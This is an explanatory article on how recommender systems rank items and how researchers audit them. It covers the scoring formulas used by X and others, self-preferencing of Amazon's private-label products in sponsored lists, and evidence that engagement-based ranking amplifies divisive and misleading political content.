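# Societal harms of recommender systems: biased product promotion and the spread of misinformation

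## How do recommender systems choose what to show, and how can outsiders test them?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as products, videos or posts, for a user, often based on that user's past behaviour. Online shops use these systems to suggest goods, streaming services to suggest films, and social media companies to fill users' feeds. One company usually runs many of them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists feeds, advertisements, comment sections, suggested accounts, notifications and autoplayed videos among the features that a single platform may build on separate recommenders.

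Critics make two main complaints about recommender systems. One is that a shop can put the products it earns more from where shoppers look first. The other is that a feed built to hold attention may give extra exposure to misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive). In both cases, critics are comparing the existing ranking with another the company could have used, so it helps to know how rankings are made.

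### From millions of items to one page

No platform can examine its whole catalogue closely each time someone opens a page. The software therefore starts with a quick, rough selection and saves the expensive calculations for the items that survive it. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because it has published parts of its code since March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the version that X released in September 2025 and described four stages behind the default "For You" feed:

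1. **Candidate sourcing** gathers some 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows; the rest come from strangers, and the software finds them through models of the user's interests and past interactions.
2. **Ranking** applies a machine-learning model that predicts how this user will react to each candidate.
3. **Filtering**, which happens both before and after ranking, removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that X has flagged as unsafe.
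4. **Mixing** assembles the page and slots in advertisements, suggested accounts and other modules.

The number of posts considered and shown varies by version. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, describes a system that scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows 35. The extra 15 are there to replace posts that later checks remove.

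An item can lose exposure at any of these stages. A post that candidate sourcing never retrieves gets no score, so a bias at that stage would not show up in the ranking formula. Most public argument is about the ranking stage, and there is some reason for this focus. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the earlier stages mainly determine which items become candidates, while the ranker's scores mainly determine how much exposure each candidate gets.

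### The ranking score

The ranking score is the number that a system computes for each item to decide its position. In its general form it is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖpₖ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

S is the score of one item for one user at one moment. The system tracks n kinds of action, numbered by k. For example, action 1 might be a like, action 2 a reply, and action 3 a purchase or a complaint. The term pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on seeing the item, wₖ is the weight of that action, and Σ means the sum over all the actions. The system sorts the candidates by S, highest first.

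A model learns the probabilities from records of past behaviour, so they are forecasts that can be more or less accurate. The weights express how much the company wants each action to count. Li and Gao call them a judgment by the platform, and the platform can easily change them. X's weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like; the set it published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. Weights can also be negative, so that a high predicted chance of a complaint lowers a post's ranking.

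The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do. JOPR explains that the formula contains no count of likes or reports already received, so it rejects a claim that circulated after the August release, that one report on X cancels out 468 likes because the weight on a report was 468 times as large as the weight on a like. Reports are also so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

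The same calculation works for other goals. When a system predicts an amount instead of a yes-or-no action, it uses the expected amount in place of the probability, as with YouTube's expected watch time. A shop can rank products by expected revenue, which is the chance that a customer buys a product multiplied by what the shop would earn from the sale.

Social media companies mostly predict engagement, meaning measurable reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explains that companies use engagement because it gives the software a usable signal for every item shown. A company may care about advertising revenue or about users coming back next year, but neither goal provides such a signal when the software must choose one post for one person.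 Developers know that engagement is an imperfect stand-in for what the company wants, so few large platforms rely on the weighted sum alone. According to JOPR, X multiplies the score of posts from strangers by 0.75, lowers the score of repeated posts by the same author, and occasionally boosts a post that few people have seen.

### Organic and sponsored places

Platforms sell or reserve some places on the page as advertising, so not every place goes to the item with the best score. Recommendations in these places are sponsored, while organic recommendations appear because of predicted relevance or other users' behaviour. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes both on Amazon's product pages, where the list headed "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" is organic and the one headed "Sponsored products related to this item" is sponsored. The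 order of the lists varies, and the two types are often interspersed. The paper cites a survey of more than 2,000 Amazon customers in which half did not realise that the product pages carried advertising.

The word "reserved" matters in that definition because a product in a sponsored place need not have an outside advertiser. Amazon told the US Congress in 2019 that it sometimes uses advertising space for its own brands and forgoes the fees it could have earned there.

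Paid placements can also affect organic ones. Sales and clicks feed the predictions used to rank organic lists, so a product that gains sales through advertising can later rise in them. On X, the software that inserts advertisements can reorder posts after they have been ranked, so that the advertisements appear beside suitable content.

### Search results, related items and feeds

A platform's freedom to choose what it shows depends on the setting. Search results are based on the query a user typed, related-item lists on the product or video already on the page, and feeds only on what the platform knows about the user. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a search term constrains the results fairly tightly, while a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends.

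When a shopper searches for AA batteries, a researcher can check the results against the query, but a feed has no such standard of relevance, so odd results there are harder to call wrong. These settings still belong in one inquiry because they use the same kinds of prediction and scoring and because people move between them. For example, a shopper searches, opens a product page, and follows the related items to goods they would not otherwise have viewed. Research on shops has concentrated on search results and related-item lists, while research on misinformation has looked more at feeds and suggested videos. A finding from one setting is a reason to look for the same effect in another, but it does not prove that the effect is there.

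### How researchers study a system they do not run

**Scraping**, the simplest approach, uses a program to load pages and copy what they display. Dash and colleagues started a crawler from one product on Amazon's Indian site and followed every recommendation until there were no new products, which gave them 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. A scrape can cover a whole product category and show which items a platform places together, but not how many people saw those placements or bought anything. Dash and colleagues also used a single Prime account in one session, so their data can't show how recommendations differ between customers.

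**Sock puppet audits** deal with personalisation by using automated accounts that imitate users and record what the system shows them. Because researchers control everything a puppet does, they can set up two accounts that differ only in the videos they watched, and any difference in later recommendations probably comes from that history. This makes puppets useful for detecting a filter bubble, in which a system responds to a user's past behaviour by showing mostly more of the same kind of content. An account scripted to click on every conspiracy video shows what the system would offer such a viewer, but researchers can't learn from it how many such viewers exist or whether a real person would have clicked.

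In **browser-extension experiments**, real users volunteer to install a small program that records the pages they visit, or that reorders or hides items before they appear. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a feed without the platform's cooperation. The sample is narrower because it includes only people who agree to install the program, usually on a desktop browser rather than in a phone app. An extension can also rearrange only what the platform has already sent, so it cannot test a different selection of candidate items.

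**Experiments run with the platform** can change the ranking for randomly chosen users and follow them through the company's records. Li and Gao cite one such study, which switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. No other method gives such direct evidence of cause and effect on ordinary users at this scale. However, the company decides which experiments happen, and outsiders can rarely repeat them. The experiments can also be too short. Product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in use, which is one reason Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. Even a long experiment changes the feed for only some users, so it would miss how the people who make posts and videos would adapt if the whole platform switched.

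**Audits of published code** look for the mechanism directly, but they are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender. Their own audit of X traced the finished feed back through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines. They found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release, including the working values of 30 ranking weights, which were all set to zero in the public files. They also found 36 references to settings in old code that no longer runs, which a less careful reader could mistake for live features.

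X has since filled part of this gap. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carries a TechCrunch report, the August 2026 release included the weights and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code, and even complete code would not show them what any user saw. Published weights also go out of date quickly. Mick, a user who reads each release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December.

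**Simulation** lets outside researchers change parts of a recommender system that they cannot change on the live platform. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 pipeline, fitted it to a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, and ran the same content through different scoring rules. Their result applies to simulated users, however, and is only as reliable as the assumptions about how those users react and share.

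Chance also plays a large part in how posts spread. In two simulations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, a post travels much further in one than in the other, even though the network and the probability of sharing are the same. In another model, a 10% cut in the chance that users see a post hardly changes its reach, while a 20% cut reduces its reach tenfold. These figures are illustrative, but they are a good reason to distrust single runs and not to assume that a small change in ranking has a small effect.

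The methods are most convincing when used together. Bekavac and Mayer note that studies of X's outputs have found amplification of low-credibility content but could not determine whether the cause was the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or something else. A code audit can narrow down the cause but cannot measure the amplification.

### Compared with what?

Every ranking puts something first, so saying that an algorithm "promotes" some kind of content means little on its own. Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the item counts as amplified.

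The usual baseline for social media is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It is easy to define and some platforms offer it, but it is not neutral. Moehring and colleagues observe that it rewards spam-like behaviour, since whoever posts most often is most often at the top. Switching to it also changes which posts can appear, as well as their order. In 2023, X's "For You" feed drew about half its candidates from accounts the user did not follow, and a chronological feed leaves all of those out. A post from one of these accounts can therefore count as "amplified" even if the ranking formula did not favour it.

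Dash and colleagues treated Amazon's organic recommendations as an unbiased baseline and asked how far the sponsored ones departed from it. That baseline is reasonable if organic recommendations simply reflect what customers look at, but advertising affects what customers look at, as the paper acknowledges. If past advertising had already lifted Amazon's own products in the organic lists, the comparison would understate the bias.

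In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) start from a more demanding standard, the recommendation that an independent adviser would give. They then list fifteen other objectives that might lead a platform to depart from it, such as sponsored placement, user retention and sales of the platform's own offers. The adviser standard is probably closest to what people mean by a fair ranking. It is also the hardest baseline to observe, because researchers have to estimate what the adviser would recommend from things like price, ratings and relevance.

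Measuring a departure from the expected ranking does not show why it occurred. Users and sellers often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for the placement, or because of self-preferencing, where a platform ranks or displays its own products or services more favourably than comparable ones from others.

### Exposure, belief and welfare

Studies of recommenders measure different outcomes, which public debate often conflates. Exposure is what appeared on someone's screen and how prominently, which researchers can measure with scrapes and recorded feeds. Belief is what the person thinks is true afterwards, and measuring it usually takes a survey, preferably before and after a change. Welfare is whether the person ends up better off. To measure it, economists who study shops estimate consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from purchases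 beyond what they pay, while researchers on social media tend to ask users about satisfaction or well-being.

A change in one of these does not necessarily change the others. In a Facebook experiment cited in Li and Gao's review, showing users less from like-minded sources produced no measurable change in their attitudes. The review also cites a study in which X's ranking amplified divisive content that users said they did not want, so more exposure and engagement came with less of what users preferred. A biased ranking could also benefit many shoppers, for example if a retailer promoted its private label (a brand it owns) over a rival product and the private-label product were just as good and cheaper.

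Measuring exposure to misinformation is also difficult because someone has to decide what counts as false. Li and Gao label posts by the credibility of the websites they link to, partly because a new claim has not yet been fact-checked when the system recommends it. Many studies similarly count content from untrustworthy sources, meaning accounts or sites that raters have found to repeatedly publish false content. These counts include accurate articles from those sources and miss false claims from anyone else.

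## Why can ranking for sales or engagement work against the user?

A recommender system can predict people's behaviour accurately and still serve them badly, because the company decides what the predictions are for. Most platforms have a stake in what a user picks. The taxonomy by Franck and Peitz lists fifteen objectives that reflect such a stake, along with that of an independent adviser, who has none.

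Six of these objectives bring in money or data immediately, for example through third-party sales or by learning what users like. Five are meant to create value later, for example by keeping users engaged or making them depend on the platform's other services. The remaining four concern influence, welfare and integrity, and range from persuading users on a third party's behalf to keeping the platform safe. Because a platform may depart from independent advice for reasons such as safety, doing so is not always an abuse.

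Three objectives lie behind most complaints about shops and feeds. Own-offer monetisation means ranking to make money from what the platform itself sells, such as private-label batteries. In sponsored recommendation, a seller pays for prominence. Engagement and retention mean keeping people using the service and bringing them back. Franck and Peitz class the first two as immediate earnings and engagement as an investment in later ones. On a feed funded by advertising, attention also earns money immediately, and the taxonomy lists this separately as generating advertising inventory, which means creating more space to sell advertisements.

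Even an adviser with no stake needs a rule for weighing quality against price. In a companion paper, Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, write the score of an offer as

s = v − αp

Here v is the estimated worth of the offer to this user in money, p is its price, and α sets how heavily the price counts. Suppose one pack of batteries is worth €10 to a shopper and sells for €6, while a better pack is worth €12 and sells for €9. With α = 1, the score is the shopper's surplus, and the cheaper pack ranks first with 4 against 3. With α = 0, the price doesn't count, and the better pack ranks first with 12 against 10. If both packs cost the same to make, the better one creates more total value, but the seller keeps more of it. Ignoring the price then amounts to giving buyers' and sellers' gains equal weight. One could defend either ranking as fair,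 and neither score includes the platform's earnings.

### A shop that ranks by what it earns

Suppose a shop has to rank three comparable products. It has learned from past behaviour how likely a shopper is to buy each one, and it knows what it would earn from each sale. The figures are invented.

| Product | Chance of a purchase | Earned per purchase | Expected earnings from clicks | Expected revenue per view |
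|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from an outside seller | 0.10 | €2 | none | €0.20 |
| B, the shop's own brand | 0.08 | €5 | none | €0.40 |
| C, sponsored | 0.05 | €2 | 0.4 × €0.50 = €0.20 | €0.30 |

Sorting by the chance of a purchase gives the order A, B, C, while sorting by expected revenue gives B, C, A. Product A, which shoppers are most likely to buy, falls from first place to last, although the predictions are equally accurate in both cases.

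The result does not depend on the exact numbers. B stays ahead of A as long as the shop earns more than €2.50 on each sale of B, and C stays ahead of A as long as the advertiser pays more than €0.25 a click. Two-thirds of the expected revenue from C comes from clicks, so the shop makes money even from shoppers who click on C but don't buy it.

The higher margin is enough to raise the shop's own brand in the ranking without anyone writing a rule to favour it, so an auditor who searched the code for a private-label bonus would find nothing. Product C also passes A, though it doesn't belong to the shop. This fits Franck and Peitz's point that a platform can produce effects similar to those of self-preferencing without favouring its own offers at all.

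Selling places in the results gives the shop another reason to depart from good advice. If shoppers easily find A in the organic results, fewer of them click on C, so C's maker has less reason to pay for a place. According to Franck and Peitz, one way a platform could exploit its position is to make the organic alternatives weaker so that it can charge more for paid prominence.

The chance that a shopper will buy a product does not measure how much the shopper benefits from it, so none of this proves that shoppers lose. Measurements are needed to establish whether Amazon favours its own products and, if it does, whether shoppers are worse off.

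### Do commissions and repeat custom keep a shop honest?

Economic theory also offers an argument in the platform's favour. A marketplace funded by commissions earns money only when somebody buys, and a shopper who finds the right product is more likely to come back. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023) write in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* that a platform with many items in one place should in principle lower search costs, improve people's decisions and sharpen competition between suppliers. Some evidence supports this. A literature review by Pires and colleagues (2025), *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cites work by Donnelly and colleagues in which some personalisation left everyone involved better off than a simple list of bestsellers.

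In the shop example, repeat purchases can make it more profitable to show A first. Showing B first earns €0.20 more per view. But if a returning shopper is worth €10 in future earnings, showing A first only needs to raise the chance that the shopper comes back by two percentage points to make up the difference. A shop that knew the effect was larger than this would show A first.

A shop can't easily tell how many future sales it loses by promoting B. The extra margin on B appears in today's accounts, while the lost sales appear months later and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else the shopper saw. A shop with few rivals may also lose few sales, since annoyed shoppers have nowhere better to go.

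Marketplaces and shoppers both want a sale, but a marketplace that charges a percentage of the price can earn more by promoting expensive products, even if fewer people buy them. At a 10% commission, a €20 product that one viewer in ten buys earns the marketplace an average of €0.20 per view, while a €60 product that one viewer in twenty buys earns €0.30.

In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien showed that a platform may deliberately make people search more than they would like, much as a supermarket puts the milk at the back. It knowingly accepts some loss of traffic because it earns more from each visit. The need for repeat customers limits this practice but does not necessarily stop it.

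Understanding the platform's motives does not fully protect shoppers either. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2022) studied a monopolist that sells an experience good, whose value buyers learn only by using it, and makes personalised recommendations to customers with different tastes. Under some conditions, the monopolist recommends the product even to people for whom the sale reduces total welfare. The same can happen when an intermediary makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the price.

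An invented example shows how ranking for sales can work against the user. A shop sells a kitchen gadget that costs €5 to supply. The gadget is worth €14 to a keen cook and €10 to an occasional one if it suits them, and €2 to either if it doesn't. It suits 60 keen cooks and 40 occasional ones. The shop can predict who they are, but the cooks can't tell in advance whether it will suit them.

- With honest recommendations, the shop can charge €10, sell to all 100 and earn €500, or charge €14, sell only to the keen cooks and earn €540.
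- With inflated recommendations, it charges €10 and also recommends the gadget to 30 keen cooks whom it does not suit. A keen cook who gets a recommendation now has a two-in-three chance of a good gadget, worth €10 on average, so buying is still just reasonable. The shop sells 130 gadgets and earns €650.

Thirty people have paid €10 for a gadget worth €2 to them, and each sale wastes €3, the difference between what the gadget cost to supply and what it is worth to its owner. With these numbers, a ban on inflated recommendations would reduce the total value created from €650 to €540, because the shop would raise its price to €14 and the occasional cooks would not buy. If the gadget suited only 40 keen cooks instead of 60, the shop would keep the price at €10 after a ban, and total value would rise from €500 to €560. Peitz and Sobolev likewise conclude that a ban may raise or lower welfare.

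Competition does not reliably prevent biased recommendations. In *Recommendation Power and Competition* (2025), Peitz and Sobolev model two firms that sell different products and compete on both prices and recommendations. Under some conditions, both firms bias their recommendations, although neither would if their products were less alike.

Sellers also react to a ranking, which makes its effect on shoppers harder to judge. If a marketplace gives more weight to price, for example, sellers have a reason to cut their prices. Shoppers gain from those cuts, but a comparison of the old and new rankings at today's prices would miss that gain. Franck and Peitz warn that an estimated harm can even become a benefit, or the reverse, once prices and sellers adjust.

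Subscription services should have the strongest reason to keep users satisfied, because their income depends on people staying. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports on a model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto in which repeated exposure changes a person's tastes. In the model, a service that pursues immediate engagement can become very good at predicting what each person will choose next while satisfying them less over time. A company that judged its recommender by the accuracy of those predictions would not detect the decline in satisfaction.

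### A feed that rewards sharing

In a feed, likes and shares take the place of purchases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user has a 0.10 chance of liking an accurate post and a 0.01 chance of sharing it. The same user has a 0.06 chance of liking a false post on the same subject and a 0.03 chance of sharing it.

If likes and shares count equally, the accurate post wins:

- accurate post: 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11
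- false post: 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09

If a share counts five times as much as a like, the false post wins:

- accurate post: 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15
- false post: 0.06 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.21

The order reverses if a share counts for more than two likes, even though the posts and the user haven't changed. X's 2023 weights counted a repost as exactly two likes, so the posts would tie on those two actions alone. The score has no term for accuracy, so being false doesn't lower the false post's score.

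The false post in the example ranks higher because people share it three times as often. If people had shared the accurate post more, the same weight on shares would have helped it instead. The effect of rewarding shares therefore depends on who shares what, and researchers have to measure separately how much false content real recommenders show people.

### How the keenest users shape everyone's feed

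The example scores each post once, whereas a real platform learns from the reactions and ranks again. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), modelled that loop for news on a social network. It runs as follows:

1. Some question has a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Readers' opinions and the available articles both follow bell curves centred on the truth, so most people and most articles are roughly right, and errors on the two sides balance.
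2. Each reader sees a ranked list. Before clicking, readers can tell only which side an article takes. More than half of them prefer articles from their own side, and a place near the top makes a click more likely.
3. After clicking, a reader finds out how extreme the article is. Some readers then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing, provided that it lies close to their own opinion. The further a reader's opinion is from the centre, the more likely that reader is to highlight at all.
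4. The platform adds 1 to the article's popularity for a click and a further η (the Greek letter eta) for a highlight. It sorts the list again and shows it to the next reader.

The assumption in step 3, that people with extreme opinions engage more, drives the main result. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that a reader is an active highlighter is

p = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the distance of the reader's opinion from the centre in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. A reader exactly at the centre never highlights anything. One standard deviation out, the probability is 39%, and two standard deviations out it is 86%.

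After many rounds, the clicks that go to articles at position y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

Here f(y) is the share of available articles at that position, and μ(y) is the rate at which their readers highlight them. When η is zero, clicks depend only on the supply of articles, most of which are near the truth. As η grows, clicks depend more on the highlighting rate. Suppose readers highlight a moderate article at a rate of 0.05 and an extreme one at 0.20. With η = 0 the two draw equal traffic, and with η = 20 the extreme article draws two and a half times as much. The moderate article remains available but ranks lower, where fewer people click on it.

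Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". They measure misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the articles people click on, so articles further from the truth count more. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased this distance from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation, the gap between what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. The formula is an approximation that assumes a straight-line relationship between an article's popularity and its average rank, and the simulations support that assumption.

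Total engagement also rises with η, so the platform's interest conflicts with the public's. A company that wants clicks and highlights will choose a high weight, while someone concerned only with misinformation and polarisation would set it near zero. Neither the readers nor the platform in the model wants to mislead anybody. The harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on others. When one reader shares an extreme article, the ranking shows it to people who would not have chosen it.

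For that reason, Germano and colleagues propose taxing the platform for every highlight. The platform would then choose a lower η, and no official would have to decide which posts were false. They suggest that governments could limit the tax to subjects such as politics and health, but warn that a platform might respond with more personalisation. In their model, giving each side a separate ranking increases engagement and polarisation but leaves misinformation about the same, because readers mostly replace articles from the other side with equally distant ones from their own.

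The credibility of the main result depends largely on which readers highlight articles. If moderate and extreme readers are equally likely to do so, the result reverses. Most readers are near the truth and promote articles near it, so a higher η reduces both misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues think this may describe film recommendations, restaurant reviews and other non-political content. For politics, they cite a study by Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which shares of political and other serious news clustered at the ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment did not. They also cite later work in which extreme articles were about four times as likely as others to reach at least 100 shares on Facebook.

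One weakness of the model is its assumption that the truth lies in the middle of public opinion, which makes any extreme article wrong by definition. Small departures from this assumption do not change the results, but Germano and colleagues acknowledge that large ones may. The model is therefore less useful for questions on which one camp is right and much of the public is wrong.

### Facebook's 2018 change

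Facebook ran something close to a test of the model in January 2018, when it rebuilt its News Feed ranking around what it called "meaningful social interactions". The new ranking gave shares and reactions more weight relative to passive signals such as clicks. Adam Mosseri, then in charge of News Feed, said Facebook would show news more widely if people shared and talked about it, and less widely if they only read it.

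According to internal documents that became public in 2021, the new score rewarded interaction between friends, which corresponds to a higher η in the model. A user's like on a post by a publisher or politician therefore did little for them. They gained when Facebook predicted that the user would reshare the post and that friends would then react, comment or reshare it in turn.

Germano and colleagues looked for an effect of the January 2018 change in 26,558 responses to Ipsos opinion polls in Italy, taken from June 2017 to June 2018. They compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, and tested whether the difference between the groups changed after January. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range of centre-left to centre-right. Afterwards, the probability of doing so rose by 4.6 percentage points more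 among the internet group than among the others. The gap between the groups had not been widening before the change, and it became statistically significant only from the third month afterwards.

Affective polarisation, meaning warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility towards the others, rose as well. The estimated increase was 0.067 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.57, or about 0.12 standard deviations. (The text of the article puts it at 0.9, which does not fit the article's own table.)

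For the United States, they used Pew Research Center surveys from 2016 to 2019 to compare Facebook users with users of other social media. After the change, Facebook users became more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Pew asked about specific platforms in only three surveys before the change and three after, which makes it harder to rule out that the groups were already diverging.

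These results fit the model but leave room for other explanations. One is Italy's general election in March 2018, although the estimates if anything grow when Germano and colleagues leave out January to March. A more serious problem is that the Italian polls did not ask about Facebook, so the study uses internet use as a proxy and cannot separate the effect of Facebook's update from that of other online changes that winter. The same update also made the feed more personalised, which the model predicts would increase polarisation too. Most importantly, the surveys recorded people's political positions and their feelings about parties, but not what they read or whether it was true, so they do not test the model's prediction about misinformation.

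The results also appear to conflict with the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, which left political attitudes unchanged. Germano and colleagues suggest that attitudes may not have changed because the experiments lasted only three months and changed the feed for only some users.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A platform could argue more simply that people click on what they like, so a feed that maximises clicks gives them what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking people what they wanted.

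In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who took part 1,730 times in all. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the first ten from a chronological feed. The researchers then showed each person the tweets from both feeds in random order and asked whether each tweet was political, what emotions it expressed and caused, and whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They compared the two feeds within each participant and had registered their analysis plan in advance.

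Overall, users liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Milli and colleagues find the small overall gain notable because earlier research had shown that the algorithm has a large effect on how long people stay.

The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier and more hostile:

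| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressing hostility to the other side | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

After reading the tweets the algorithm selected, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and a little better about their own side, by 0.08. The bottom rows of the table show that, unlike a filter bubble, the ranking gave people more tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did, but what they saw made them like that side less. Across all tweets, readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, and also somewhat more happiness.

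The gap between political tweets and other tweets resembles the contrast that Germano and colleagues draw between political news and entertainment, but the Twitter study did not test their mechanism. It also did not measure misinformation, and a tweet's tone does not show whether it is accurate. The results do suggest that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want to see.

The study has limitations. Its participants were younger than American adults overall and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 41% in a national election survey). They judged only the top ten tweets in each feed, at one point in Twitter's history. The comparison also doesn't capture any long-run effect on what people write. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promotes them, the chronological feed will already contain some of that anger, and the study would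 understate the algorithm's influence.

Ranking by what users say they want could make a feed calmer but also more one-sided. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and most of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level.

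The researchers avoided most of this with a small adjustment, breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. The resulting feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, was much less divisive, and did not show them more of their own side's views. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. They did not recommend giving up engagement data, since surveys can be costly and cover far less.

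## Does Amazon favour its own products?

Amazon runs a marketplace, sells goods on it and owns brands that compete with those of outside sellers, so it has the same motive as the shop in the earlier example. Researchers have looked for favouritism in lists of related items, in search results and in Amazon's choice of a default seller when several offer the same product. The evidence is strongest for advertising slots and other special placements. Researchers disagree about ordinary search results, mainly because Amazon's products are often cheaper and have more reviews than their rivals, and nobody outside the company can say exactly how high they should rank on merit.

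### Two networks of the same products

Dash and colleagues turned the lists they had copied from Amazon's Indian site into two networks, one from the organic lists and one from the sponsored lists. Each product is a point, and an arrow runs from product A to product B if A's page recommends B. Both networks contain the same products, so they differ only in their arrows.

The researchers chose narrow categories so that most of the products competed directly with each other. Amazon's private labels made up about 1.5% of the backpacks and 0.3% of the batteries.

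Their simplest measure, promotion, is the number of arrows that point to a product, or in other words the number of other pages that recommend it. At least 94% of the private labels had one or more sponsored recommendations, while more than half of the other products had none. About half of all product pages carried a sponsored recommendation for an Amazon product, compared with about 15% for organic recommendations. The averages were:

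| Average number of pages recommending each product | Organic | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

According to Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, only 17 of the batteries were Amazon's. Multiplying by the averages gives a rough idea of their share:

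- organic: 17 × 46 = 782 of 58,153 recommendations, or 1.3%
- sponsored: 17 × 520 = 8,840 of 54,377 recommendations, or 16%

About a sixth of the sponsored recommendations went to 0.3% of the batteries. The rise was much smaller for backpacks, from about 2% of organic recommendations to just under 5% of sponsored ones.

Part of the gap exists because 4,357 of the 5,335 batteries from other brands had no sponsored recommendations. But even among batteries that appeared in a sponsored list at least once, Amazon's averaged 553 recommendations and other brands' averaged 46, according to the 2024 article.

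Counting arrows treats a recommendation on an obscure page the same as one on a popular page. To correct for this, Dash and colleagues also measured exposure with the random-surfer model, which computer scientists originally developed to estimate how often people would reach each page on the web. It works as follows:

1. An imaginary shopper starts on one product's page.
2. With probability 0.85, the shopper follows a recommendation on that page. Amazon showed recommendations in groups of seven, and the shopper is likelier to choose from the early groups. An item in group t has the weight p(1 − p)^(t−1). With p = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 for the first group, 0.25 for the next and so on.
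3. With probability 0.15, the shopper ignores the recommendations and jumps to some other product, more often one with many customer ratings.
4. The process repeats many times. A product's exposure is the share of all visits that it receives in the long run.

The researchers ran the model on each network and called a product under-exposed if its sponsored exposure was more than 20% below its organic exposure. By this measure, 76% of batteries and 68% of backpacks were under-exposed. Amazon's own batteries had 160% more exposure in the sponsored network than in the organic one, receiving nearly a quarter of all visits and overtaking Duracell as the most exposed brand. Amazon's backpacks received about 5.5% of visits. Changing the jump probability made little difference to the overall pattern.

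The model describes how sponsored lists would steer someone who followed only those lists. Real shoppers see both kinds of list on the same page, so the model probably overstates the effect of sponsored lists on an ordinary visit.

### Are the organic lists a fair baseline?

The organic lists already recommended Amazon's batteries about four times as often as other batteries. Past advertising may have caused some of that lead, or shoppers may have liked Amazon's batteries. If advertising contributed, the comparison understates the bias.

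A more serious problem is that sponsored lists can be expected to differ from organic ones even if Amazon treats all sellers equally, because they show the products of companies that advertise. The exposure of Duracell, an outside brand, was also 43% higher in the sponsored network than in the organic one. Dash and colleagues could not see whether Amazon's brands bid and pay for their places as outside brands do, which they would need to know to distinguish favouritism from heavy advertising. They point out that Amazon runs the auction for these places, may know what rivals are bidding, and can reserve space for itself.

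They did check whether better products explained the gap, using a regression that accounted for each product's average rating and number of ratings, the seller's rating, and whether Amazon handled the delivery. Converted into multiples, their estimates are:

| Recommendations for Amazon's private labels, compared with similar products | Organic | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 2.6 times as many | 15 times as many |
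| Backpacks | 17% fewer | 2.1 times as many |

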